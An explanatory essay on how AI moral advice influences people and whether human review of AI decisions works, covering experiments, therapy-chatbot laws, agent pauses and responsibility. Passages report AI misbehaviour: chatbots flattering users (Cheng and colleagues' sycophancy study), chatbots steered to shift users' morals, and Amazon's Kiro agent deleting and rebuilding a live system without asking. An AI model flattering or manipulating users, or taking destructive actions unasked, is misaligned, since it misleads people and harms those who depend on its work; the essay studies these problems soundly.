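Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) provided the first evidence that a chatbot's inconsistent moral advice influences people, in *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*. Two weeks after ChatGPT's release in 2022, they asked it in several wordings whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Some answers favoured the sacrifice and others opposed it. They kept three of each kind and showed one answer to each of 1,851 Americans, labelled as coming from ChatGPT or from a moral adviser. Each participant then judged either the classic trolley problem,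 in which a switch can divert the trolley, or the bridge version, in which the only way to stop it is to push a stranger onto the track.

The advice shifted judgements in both versions, and the ChatGPT label barely weakened its effect. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) report that, in the bridge version, 63% of participants given ChatGPT's argument for the sacrifice approved of pushing the stranger, compared with 25% of those given its argument against.

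Participants also underestimated the advice's effect. When asked whether they would have made the same judgement without it, 80% said yes. That figure alone doesn't prove them wrong, because a 38-point gap between two groups could arise if the advice had changed the judgement of only about one in five participants. Their answers about what they would otherwise have chosen are better evidence. If participants had correctly discounted the advice's effect, those answers would have been alike whichever advice they had read, but the gap remained.

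Krügel and colleagues analysed only the 767 participants who could afterwards identify both the adviser and the advice. They had planned this exclusion, but it removed 59% of the sample, and people who read advice attentively may be easier to influence than people who skim it. The study also had no group that judged without advice.

Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, compared advised participants in Japan with an unadvised group. The advice changed judgements about the switch dilemma but had no significant effect on those about the bridge dilemma, perhaps because pushing someone to their death provokes stronger feelings. The American result held up better when Krügel and colleagues repeated the bridge version with 1,269 people. 70% approved of pushing after advice to do so, compared with 27% after advice not to. Removing ChatGPT's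 arguments and leaving only its recommendation made no significant difference. They suspect that people accept almost any advice that gets them out of a dilemma.

*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) examined everyday choices, such as whether to sell a laptop to an uncle for the agreed $200 after finding that it would fetch $300 online. In one study, 663 people in the UK answered before and after an AI adviser recommended the selfish option. Their answers moved about 8 points towards that option on a 100-point scale, whether the adviser gave good reasons or merely restated the problem. When the adviser gave absurd reasons, such as that laptops become sentient and feel underappreciated, answers moved about 7 points the other way.

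In another study by Landes and colleagues, an adviser that had just given people useless answers, such as suggesting interpretive dance and potted plants to a participant with idle teammates, was as persuasive as a competent one. They infer that people defer to any advice that seems good enough. But in the study of reasons, the average participant still leaned towards the unselfish option afterwards, so the advice mostly shifted people's views without reversing them.

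A chatbot's influence on people's moral judgements can last at least two weeks. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 124 people discuss 20 dilemmas with a version of GPT-4o that defended either strict moral rules or the greatest overall benefit. Each group moved towards its chatbot's principles. Two weeks later, the difference between the groups was smaller but still clear. However, people judged the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered their answers.

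Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found a similar persistence in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, among the 47 of 53 participants who returned. They conclude that people did not notice the influence, because they rated the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than a neutral one. That is weak evidence, since someone can notice a chatbot pushing them and still find it unconvincing. In both experiments the researchers had told the chatbots which way to push, so the results show more about what a developer could do to users than about what ordinary advice does.

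Chatbots consistently flatter users when giving ordinary advice. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The models still supported the person asking in 51% of cases where a Reddit forum had agreed that the person was in the wrong.

They then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering model or a franker one. Those who used the flattering model were about 25% more convinced that they were right and about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. A separate experiment found that labelling such replies as AI-written made no significant difference. Participants also trusted the flattering replies more, so a company that makes its model less flattering may lose customers.

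### Should a person review the advice?

The main argument for review is that people like Tom bear the consequences of the advice but can't give their side of the story. Maya may not notice how much the chatbot has changed her view, and a warning label probably won't protect her. The chatbot's answer may also depend on how she happened to phrase the question. Teng and colleagues cite an estimate that ChatGPT has 900 million weekly users, so even a slight bias in one model could shift moral opinion across whole countries.

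The number of conversations makes individual review very hard. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* cites OpenAI's figure of roughly a billion messages a day, and the number is probably higher now. If one message in a thousand asked for moral advice, reviewing them at two minutes each would take more than 4,000 eight-hour shifts a day. Review would also delay Maya's answer.

Privacy is a stronger objection, because adding staff would make the problem worse. Software would have to screen every message to find the one in a thousand. A stranger would then read about Tom's sick pay and second job, which Maya mentioned in confidence and Tom never agreed to share. People with the most sensitive questions, such as those about an affair or a violent relative, would have the most reason to stop asking.

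Adults are also free to take bad advice. Nobody approves what a priest, a friend or a newspaper columnist tells Maya before she hears it, and she can ignore the chatbot or ask another one. Reviewers employed to correct moral advice would have to decide what counts as good advice, and a company or government that imposed its view on millions of private conversations would be more worrying than a chatbot that gives inconsistent advice.

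These objections seem to rule out reviewing each answer, but not testing the product, because a developer can test a model on invented dilemmas without reading anyone's messages. Krügel and colleagues go further and want chatbots to decline to take a moral stance, ideally while giving arguments on both sides. They concede that chatbots may fail to recognise everyday dilemmas, and they also want users to learn to ask for counter-arguments. A flat refusal would leave Maya with no help. Arguments without a recommendation might serve her better, since people seem to follow a recommendation whatever reasons come with it, but none of these experiments tested whether they would.

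### What have lawmakers required instead?

Lawmakers have mostly regulated chatbots that act as therapists. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, passed in 2025, allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy. They may use AI for administrative work and tasks such as keeping notes, but may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients, detect their emotions or make therapeutic decisions by itself. AI may draft a treatment plan only if the professional reviews and approves it. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

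The Act therefore requires human review of documents that a therapist can read before using them, and bans AI from the live conversation, where review would be impractical. It exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help materials that don't claim to offer therapy. Maya's question almost certainly falls outside the Act, even if she is upset, because she isn't seeking treatment. A chatbot that advertised itself as a counsellor and gave her the same answer might well break the law.

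Nevada passed similar limits in 2025, and Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont followed in 2026, according to *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026). Vermont bars AI from delivering mental health services independently, while Tennessee only forbids systems that present themselves as qualified professionals. Lopopolo (2026) reports that Utah lets the chatbots operate if they disclose that they are AI and protect users' data, and that New York requires them to detect users at risk of self-harm.

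California came closest to requiring review of the advice itself. Its Senate Bill 903 would have required a licensed professional to validate AI-generated advice in mental health treatment (So, 2026, *California pitches bill to block use of artificial intelligence chatbots*). Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, according to *California Vetoed Its AI Therapy Bill (SB 903)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026).

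Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes draft Chinese rules for companion chatbots under which a human would have to take over whenever a user clearly raised self-harm, and calls the requirement "striking and logistically complicated". The final rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. A takeover duty is easier to defend than general review, because the danger is grave and software can often recognise it. It would still need trained staff at all hours, and it doesn't show how to handle Maya's question, which isn't an emergency.

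### Rules that developers write for themselves

The most specific rules for ordinary moral advice come from AI companies. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to offer balanced perspectives, be wary of promoting its own views and encourage people to think for themselves, partly because it talks to so many people at once. Anthropic also asks Claude to be frank and not to give vague answers just to avoid controversy. These aims conflict when Maya wants a straight answer about Tom.

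In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI instructed the models not to flatter users or simply agree with them. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, including human agency.

Publishing such rules is useful because outsiders can test a model against them. But the companies can rewrite the rules when they like, and a rule doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. OpenAI's GPT-4o was among the models in Cheng and colleagues' tests of flattery. Neither document gives Tom any way to complain.

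### When an agent makes the choice

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as searching records, writing messages and making payments. Snoswell and colleagues distinguish it from an adviser because it acts in the user's place. Suppose a bicycle company tells an agent to settle 300 complaints as cheaply as possible. Halfway through, the agent reads a workshop note warning that one batch of brakes can fail in the rain. A customer whose bicycle has brakes from that batch has complained only about a squeak. The agent can offer her a free adjustment without mentioning the fault, or it can tell her about the fault.

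Nobody asked the agent a moral question, but Snoswell and colleagues argue that an agent has to reason about ethics as it works unless developers can foresee and settle every ethical conflict in advance. Researchers have barely tested whether models can do this. Of the 69 papers in their survey, 66 used fixed cases and only two used interactive ones. By their assessment, only one paper made models pick out the morally relevant details from raw information, as the agent would have to do with the workshop note. Three papers tested whether a model could tell that it needed more information.

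The duties of review would probably not apply here, because leaving a fault out of an email is hardly a decision about the customer's legal position. Product safety law may still require the company to warn customers, whether a person or an AI writes the replies. Who should pay if the brakes fail is a separate question.

Requiring a person to approve every step would be a poor remedy. At 20 steps per complaint, the reviewer would get 6,000 requests, mostly to open an order or look up a price. Spending just ten seconds on each would take nearly 17 hours. A worse problem is that failing to mention the brakes is an omission, so no step would ask the reviewer to approve it. The reviewer would see a polite message offering a free adjustment and would approve it, unless the screen also showed the workshop note.

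### Where should an agent have to pause?

A pause is most useful just before the agent does something that affects another person or is hard to undo, such as sending a message, paying money or deleting a record. Anthropic's constitution similarly says that waiting for a person is most likely to be worth the delay just before a destructive action, but it leaves Claude to judge when it is about to take one. The bicycle company could enforce the pause itself by withholding the agent's permission to send messages.

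Pausing before all 300 replies would bring back much of the tedium. The company could let the agent send routine replies without a pause and hold any reply written after the agent has opened a record that mentions injury or a safety defect. Ordinary software can check this from the agent's log, so the pause doesn't depend on the agent recognising a moral problem. The check would miss a note that described the fault in unexpected words, so the agent should also be able to stop and ask.

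A manager who sees the workshop note can then decide once what to tell every customer with a bicycle from that batch, and the agent can apply the decision to all of them. This takes far less time than approving each message separately and treats the customers alike.

Waiting can also be dangerous, as it was in Libert and colleagues' chemical leak scenario. The customer may ride home in the rain before a manager answers the question. A required pause therefore needs a deadline and a safe temporary action. Here the agent could tell the customer not to ride until the company has checked her brakes, which would cause little inconvenience and give the manager time to decide.

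In the tenant's case, the software should pause for a manager's approval before it files at nine o'clock. Approving every earlier step, such as each summary of a tenant's messages, would be impractical, but a manager who has to approve the filing can check the summary against the original messages.

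## Do human reviewers correct AI decisions?

A manager who must approve an AI's filing against a tenant might stop a mistake, approve it anyway, or change a sound decision for a bad reason. Whether mandatory review protects tenants depends on how often each happens.

### When does review reduce errors?

Suppose an AI system gets a share e of its decisions wrong. Reviewers fix a share c of the wrong decisions, but they also spoil a share w of the right ones. The share of decisions that are wrong after review is

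e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

so review reduces errors only if ec is greater than (1 − e)w.

For example, a model decides 1,000 tenants' requests and gets 100 wrong. Managers then change 4% of the 900 correct decisions to wrong ones, adding 36 errors. If they correct half of the model's errors, 50 remain, and the total is 86, or 8.6%. If they correct only a fifth, 80 remain, and the total is 116, or 11.6%. The table shows the share of a model's errors that reviewers must correct to offset the errors they add.

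| AI decisions that are wrong | If reviewers spoil 4% of right decisions | If reviewers spoil 2% of right decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16% | 8% |
| 10% | 36% | 18% |
| 5% | 76% | 38% |
| 3% | Impossible | 65% |

As a model improves, its reviewers have to be more careful about what they change. If the model errs in 3% of cases, reviewers who wrongly change 4% of its correct decisions add more errors than they remove, even if they correct every mistake.

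The formula weights all errors equally, though a wrongful eviction filing may do much more harm than an undeserved extra month. Suppose all 1,000 decisions are refusals, and a wrongful refusal counts as three times as bad as a wrongful extension. Without review, the 100 wrongful refusals add up to 300 units of harm. If managers catch only a fifth of them, the remaining 80 account for 240 units, and the 36 wrongful extensions the managers add bring the total to 276. Review then reduces harm even though it raises the number of errors from 100 to 116. Setting the weight at three is a moral choice, like setting the benefits office's fraud threshold.

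### What can "wrong" mean when the answer is disputed?

Measuring e, c or w requires deciding which decisions are wrong. For moral decisions, it seems safest to count only clear failures, such as a factual error, a broken instruction, an irrelevant reason or an indefensible verdict. A manager who replaces one defensible answer with another then counts as neither correcting an error nor introducing one.

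Most researchers avoid having to decide what the right answer is by choosing tasks where it is already known. Others check whether something that should be irrelevant, such as an applicant's gender, affects the outcome. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure called algorithmic sensitivity, which doesn't require a right answer. It compares how often people decide in someone's favour after seeing the more favourable of two AI scores with how often they do so after seeing the less favourable one. If the rates are 40% and 30%, the sensitivity is 10 percentage points. A low figure means that differences between the AI scores have little effect on people's decisions. It doesn't mean that the decisions are good, since a manager who decided by tossing a coin would have a sensitivity of zero.

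### Does a person improve on the AI?

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), Green surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies. Some restrict decisions made solely by an algorithm, some protect officials' discretion to disagree with it, and others require "meaningful" oversight. Green compared these expectations with research on how people use algorithms, and concluded that people cannot reliably meet any of them. People often reject good advice from algorithms and accept bad advice. In one example, police in London judged face-recognition matches to be correct at three times the actual rate. Green adds that the policies can do harm, because a promise of human oversight makes a faulty algorithm seem safe to adopt.

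Much of this research measures how accurately people predict outcomes, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again. Accuracy is not always a fair test of a moral decision. Lee and colleagues note that when Virginia gave judges risk scores for sentencing, the judges were lenient towards young defendants with high scores. Young people reoffend more often, but many people think they deserve more mercy. A judge who overrides a score can therefore make a better moral decision even if the score predicts reoffending more accurately.

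In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences in average performance in standard deviations, using Hedges' g. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.23). In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so most of the experiments resemble the review of single cases.

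Results varied widely around this average, depending on the task. The combination outperformed both people and the AI on tasks where people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but adding a person lowered performance where the AI was better (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments that used the same design for several tasks, people classifying birds were right 81% of the time alone, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI.

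Most of that AI was not generative, but the problem has persisted with generative AI. It might have been fading, since *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall gain or loss in the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, then used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). The agreement with the earlier analysis is hard to dismiss, although only 171 of the 1,955 measurements included the AI working alone and the agents may have misread some studies.

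The value of requiring human review depends on whether the reviewer knows or judges something better than the AI does. Some questions in the tenant's case have right answers, such as whether she was in hospital and what she promised. A manager who can phone her has an advantage over the model on these questions, but one who has only the model's summary has almost none.

### Why do reviewers miss errors?

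Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when one's own evidence contradicts it. For example, a manager might read the hospital letter and still approve the refusal because the model recommended it. People can also fail to act because the machine raised no alarm, for instance by never opening a file the software marked as routine.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Experience reduced the effect, but it was still large. The AI was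 simulated and wrong unusually often, so the figures are better evidence of how people respond to bad advice than of how often hospitals make such mistakes.

A more accurate system can make its reviewers less careful. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a study in which recruiters given a better AI read résumés less closely and performed worse than recruiters given one that the researchers had deliberately made imperfect. In the error model, c may fall as e falls. *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) reports an online prediction task in which the 292 participants were less likely to adjust the algorithm's least accurate recommendations. Letting people adjust the recommendations made them more willing to use the algorithm but made the decisions less accurate.

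Time pressure increases the AI's influence on reviewers, though perhaps by less than one would expect. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made estimates alone and then again with an AI's recommendation. Raising the AI's number by ten points raised the expert's final answer by about 4.1 points without time pressure and 4.8 points with it. But these experts had already formed their own opinions. A manager who approves sixty files in ten minutes has no time to do that, and may have only the AI's answer to go on.

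Reviewers also need real authority, which an organisation can weaken without forbidding disagreement. Prison officials in Catalonia use a system called RisCanvi to assess whether inmates will reoffend. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports that officials depart from its rating only 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the inmates it rates as high risk go on to reoffend. As with the Durham police, frequent agreement proves little by itself, since most of the ratings may be low and correct. However, an official who changes a rating needs a second person to validate the change, while one who accepts it does not, so busy officials have a reason to accept the rating.

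### When overriding brings prejudice back

Reviewers who disagree with an AI may do so for a bad reason. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe how the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose between two applicants 12 times, either for a job adding up numbers or for a small loan. The applicants were real people who had already done the sums or decided how much of a loan to repay, so the researchers could pay the professionals according to how well their choices turned out.

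About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw grades from a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. The researchers told participants which AI they had, and warned users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the fair AI and the generic AI equally. Without AI, they tended to favour women and Germans. The fair AI removed the preference for women but not the one for Germans. With the generic AI, the professionals discriminated against women and Italians. They picked the applicant the generic AI clearly preferred only about 55% of the time, but even a weak influence can change how a whole group fares if it works in the same direction in every case.

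Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals were unwilling to follow algorithms (algorithm aversion) and overrode the AI partly to satisfy their own prejudices. Their results support a slightly milder conclusion, that review reintroduced human prejudice but didn't amplify it. The professionals' own preferences affected their choices about as much with either AI as without one.

The experiment was also a hard test for reviewers, because they saw no facts about the applicants that the generic AI lacked and could add little except their own tastes. Most would have earned more by following the AI, including the discriminatory one, so they had a financial reason to ignore the warning. That makes the experiment more relevant to the landlord, whose manager also works for someone with money at stake. In follow-up interviews, professionals put their company's interests ahead of their own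 view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

Other evidence is mixed. Lee and colleagues describe a Kentucky reform that gave judges a default bail recommendation based on risk scores. Judges set harsher conditions than the default more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones. But in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who screen calls about child abuse used their discretion to narrow a racial gap in how often calls led to an investigation. The gap between Black and white children would have been 20% under the algorithm alone, but was 9% after staff made their decisions. Reviewers can evidently correct a system's bias or add their own, and an organisation has to compare their overrides across groups to know which they are doing.

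### How do reviewers handle moral and discretionary cases?

Few experiments have tested whether human reviewers correct AI-made moral decisions. *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems* (2025) observes that researchers have studied moral deliberation far less than the technical and organisational sides of oversight. The studies below come fairly close, but none had professionals review a language model's verdict on what a real person deserves.

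In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) gave 165 people in Russia 18 trolley-type dilemmas. Some heard six actors, posing as other participants, agree on an answer that most people would reject. Others heard the same answer in a synthetic voice that they took to be an AI, either alone or with a sentence or two of reasoning. The AI influenced people nearly as much as the actors did when it gave reasons, but less when it gave none. On an index where lower numbers mean more conformity, the average was 1.12 with the actors, 1.23 with the AI that gave reasons, and 1.56 with the AI that gave none.

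Krügel and colleagues, by contrast, found that removing ChatGPT's reasons did not significantly change its influence. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show whether a model's reasons affect its influence. But both suggest that a reviewer who reads the model's verdict before thinking about the case may adopt it, even on a plainly moral question. The participants had nothing at stake and knew that nobody would be hurt, so a manager deciding a real tenant's case might resist more.

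Experienced admissions officers seemed to resist the influence of AI scores in Lee and colleagues' study during real admissions at a selective American university. Two models, trained on slightly different past data, scored 19,545 applications from 1 to 10 and gave different scores to 73.2% of them. For each applicant, the researchers randomly chose which score the officers saw. Where the scores differed, showing the higher one raised the chance of admission by only 0.42 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

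Admissions resemble the tenant's case in that officers weigh competing claims and no answer is clearly correct. But these applicants had only about a 4% chance of getting in, and the data cannot exclude an effect of one percentage point, which would improve that chance by about a quarter. The university also presented the score as a rough guide to which files deserved attention, and officers had essays and recommendation letters to read. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the officers may have given the scores little weight. If so, the scores' quirks would have had little effect on decisions even though the officers were not checking the scores.

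The most encouraging evidence comes from child protection, where Grimon and Mills (2025, *Better Together?*) ran a randomised trial on 4,681 reports of suspected abuse or neglect. Teams of about five social workers had to decide within minutes which families to investigate, weighing the possible danger to a child against the intrusion into a family's life. For randomly chosen reports, the teams could also see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the child would end up in foster care, and were free to ignore it.

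Children whose teams had access to the score later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, though the overall rate of investigation hardly changed. The workers did not just investigate the cases with the highest scores. Notes from their discussions suggest that the score directed their attention to things it did not capture, such as a recent change in the family. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams also did better than the algorithm would have done without them, but the evidence for this is weaker than for the result on injuries because the law did not allow them to test the algorithm alone. The trial is therefore strong evidence that AI can help people decide, but it only indirectly supports the claim that people correct AI.

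Evidence from courts is less encouraging. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, reports that the first randomised trial of a pretrial risk tool found no clear effect. But Grimon and Mills point out that the trial covered a single judge. *Man and machine* also describes a study of 62 judges in which some outperformed the algorithm, apparently because they were better at identifying what mattered in information the algorithm did not have. The same information seems to have misled other judges. A law that only requires "a judge" or "a manager" to review a decision does not ensure that the reviewer will improve on the algorithm.

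### Can better design fix the problem?

Defenders of human review can fairly reply that most of these failures come from poorly designed reviews. Researchers often show people the AI's answer, give them no new information and little time, and then find that they add nothing. Vaccaro and colleagues think organisations should keep looking for better ways to combine people and AI.

The simplest remedy is to make reviewers decide before they see the AI's answer. Agudo and colleagues tested this by asking 150 people in Spain to judge three criminal cases from witness statements. In the third case, a supposed AI system contradicted the statements. Of the people who judged before seeing its answer, 66.2% got the case right, compared with 36.8% of those who judged afterwards.

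The benefit did not last once the first group saw the AI's wrong answer and could revise their verdicts. Only 43.2% were then right, which was not significantly better than the 34.2% in the other group at the same step. Few people in either group adopted the AI's verdict outright. Nearly half of all participants settled on "medium" probability of guilt, perhaps as a compromise. A second experiment with 260 people and nine cases produced a similar pattern. The evidence is mixed, however, because Agudo and colleagues cite two earlier studies, one on pretrial risk and one on choosing healthier meals, in which judging first did improve the assisted decisions.

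These results suggest that an organisation should keep the reviewer's first judgement instead of inviting the reviewer to revise it. If the manager writes "give her the four months" and the model's output is "refuse", the disagreement is useful information, which is lost if the manager then moves towards the model's answer. Agudo and colleagues propose sending such disagreements to a third party. They did not test that arrangement, but it follows sensibly from their findings.

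Explanations are a less certain remedy. Green cites studies in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more. In the newer analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, people gained more from AI that gave explanations, though this is only an association. Both findings would make sense if explanations mainly make people follow the AI more, which helps when it is right and hurts when it is wrong. In the tenant's case, the model's stated reason, "She broke an earlier promise", is most useful as something for the manager to check, by looking at what happened two years ago and at what the reason leaves out.

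Training and warnings alone do not seem to be enough. Green reports that automation bias persists despite training and explicit instructions to verify the system's output, and professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study discriminated despite a warning. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Centre's summary of that study, recommends clear guidelines on when to override, continuous monitoring of results, and giving reviewers data about their own performance and possible biases. These proposals are reasonable, but the study did not test them.

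Dividing the work between people and AI may help more than having people check the AI's decisions. In the newer analysis, people and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task, although the studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways. The letting software could check the ledger and gather the tenant's messages, leaving the manager to judge whether to trust the tenant's promise. The manager would then be making the decision rather than reviewing one, which might be better whenever the moral question is the part people are supposed to be good at.

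If the landlord keeps the model's verdict and adds human review, the evidence supports using a manager who reads the tenant's own words, can ring her, records an answer before seeing the model's, and needs no more permission to overrule the model than to agree with it. A colleague should settle cases where the manager and the model disagree. At five minutes a file, sixty files would take five hours, so the landlord would probably limit review to refusals, which can do the most harm. The manager might still be prejudiced or careless.

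The landlord can find out by testing the managers. A vendor could slip in invented files that contain a definite mistake, such as a ledger that omits a payment, and count how many the managers catch. Invented files with sound decisions would show how often they wrongly overturn one. At the 10% error rate in the first example, managers have to catch more than 36% of mistakes. If they caught 25 out of 50 planted mistakes, the true rate would probably lie between 37% and 63%, just enough to conclude that they pass. If they caught 10 out of 20, the true rate could be as low as 30%. A landlord with several dozen flats would take a long time to run 50 such tests without the managers noticing, but a vendor could spread them across all its customers.

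## Who answers when an AI moral decision does harm?

Suppose the manager approves the filing even though the hospital letter is in the file. The tenant loses the flat, and several landlords turn her down because of the eviction record. She spends five months in temporary rooms that cost €3,000 more than her old rent, and her doctor diagnoses depression. The vendor sold a model that marks down third-person summaries, the landlord gave the manager ten minutes for sixty files, and the manager clicked "approve", so each of them can blame the other two.

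The tenant may want someone to admit fault, explain the decision or pay for her losses, and the same person need not do all three. For example, a parent who did nothing wrong may owe money for a window that their small child broke.

### Is there a responsibility gap?

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody can fairly be blamed. We normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible for what it does. But the makers and operators of a learning machine cannot predict its future behaviour, even in principle, so Matthias concluded that we cannot hold them morally responsible or liable for it. Society could either stop using such machines, which Matthias considered unrealistic, or face a gap in responsibility that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

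In a related 2007 argument about autonomous weapons, Sparrow held that a war is fought justly only if we can hold someone responsible for wrongful deaths. Suppose a weapon that picks its own targets bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Its programmers may have warned that it could make mistakes, the commander did not choose the target, and nobody can meaningfully punish the machine. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

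Both arguments seem to require too much foresight. A brewery that knows one bottle in ten thousand will burst can decide whether to sell the bottles without knowing which customer will get hurt. Similarly, although the vendor could not have predicted the verdict on this tenant, it could have measured how often a third-person summary changes the verdict, as van Nuenen and Sachdeva did. A gap is more plausible when no reasonable test would have revealed the fault.

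One reply to Matthias is that people can accept responsibility in advance. The landlord could agree to answer for every decision the software makes, including those nobody could have foreseen. The tenant would then have someone to explain the refusal and perhaps compensate her. The landlord would still not deserve blame for an undetectable fault, but the tenant might not mind much. The lack of blame matters more in war or criminal punishment, where compensation is a poor substitute for holding a wrongdoer to account.

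Organisations also already answer for their tools. Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer, Jake Moffatt, wrong information about fares for bereaved travellers, and the airline refused to honour it. Air Canada argued before a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity", but the tribunal rejected this in 2024 and awarded Moffatt C$812. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, note that the case was unusually simple, with one victim, one clear cause and a tribunal able to hear it. It also had a right answer, because anyone could compare the chatbot's advice with the airline's fare policy, whereas the tenant has no such policy to cite.

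*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven, 2018) proposes preventing the responsibility gap through design. It sets two conditions for a system to be under meaningful human control. Under the "tracking" condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. Under the "tracing" condition, an outcome must always be traceable to at least one person in the chain of design and operation who understands what the system can do and their own responsibility for it.

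The letting software fails the tracking condition, because the landlord wanted to help deserving tenants and the model reacted to grammar. The manager's signature does not fix this. It attaches a name to the decision, but a manager who knows nothing about the model's weaknesses does not satisfy the tracing condition. A well-tested model might meet both conditions without anyone approving individual cases, as long as a competent person chose and monitored it. Meaningful human control is therefore a different requirement from having a human in the loop.

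### When the reviewer takes the blame

The researcher M. C. Elish calls a person who takes the blame for a system they could barely control a "moral crumple zone". The person protects the company and the reputation of its technology, much as a car's crumple zone protects the passengers by absorbing the force of a crash.

Medsker and Virmani apply the idea to an outage at Amazon in December 2025. Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, was assigned to fix a defect in a service for tracking cloud costs. It deleted and rebuilt the live system without asking anyone, and customers in mainland China lost the service for 13 hours. Amazon attributed the outage to "user error" because an engineer's permissions had been too broad. Narrower permissions would have prevented the deletion, but the engineer could not have stopped Kiro once it started, and Amazon had never extended its two-person approval rule to agents'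 actions.

Medsker and Virmani also argue that compulsory human review often shields companies from liability. Once a company can point to a required review step, the blame falls on the person who should have caught the error. This is plausible, but their cases are weak evidence for it, because no reviewer approved the harmful action in any of them. Kiro did not ask for approval, for example, and Air Canada's chatbot answered Moffatt directly.

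The tenant's case shows more clearly how a duty to review could create a crumple zone. If a proper review takes five minutes, the manager had time for only two of the sixty files and could not fairly be blamed for missing the hospital letter in one of the other 58. Yet the landlord, who set the pace, has the manager's signature on every file. Reviewers miss many errors even under better conditions, so a law that requires a signature but not adequate time will regularly lead to reviewers being blamed for errors they had no time to catch.

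A manager who has half an hour, reads the letter and approves the refusal to avoid an argument with the landlord deserves some blame. So does one who signs a statement that they read all sixty files when they didn't. Reviewers with a professional licence may have the most to lose, since a doctor who signs an insurer's refusals could face discipline as well as dismissal. That risk gives the doctor a reason to read carefully, and to refuse the job if the insurer won't allow enough time.

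### If a council had used the model

If a council in England had used the same model to decide whether the tenant should get emergency help with her rent, she could apply for judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public body acted lawfully. The court could ask whether the official had found out enough to make the decision, but it would not decide whether she deserved the money. That limit makes judicial review better suited to moral decisions than it may seem.

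The Tameside duty, as English lawyers call it, requires a minister to ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. Lord Diplock set out this requirement in a 1976 case about schools. A newly elected council in Tameside wanted to keep its grammar schools instead of carrying out a plan for comprehensive schools that the Education Secretary had approved. He doubted that the council could select pupils in time, partly because teachers had threatened not to cooperate, and ordered it to follow the plan. But he had failed to establish whether the council could manage a reasonably satisfactory selection without the teachers.

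An official who refused the tenant based on a one-line summary might fail the same test. Samiul Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, argues that the duty should also extend to the AI system itself. (This is not the Huq who proposed a right to a well-calibrated machine decision.) Officials who rely heavily on a recommendation should first make reasonable inquiries into whether the system is suitable and reliable. On this view, an official who read the tenant's file but didn't know that summaries change the model's verdicts would still have decided without an important fact.

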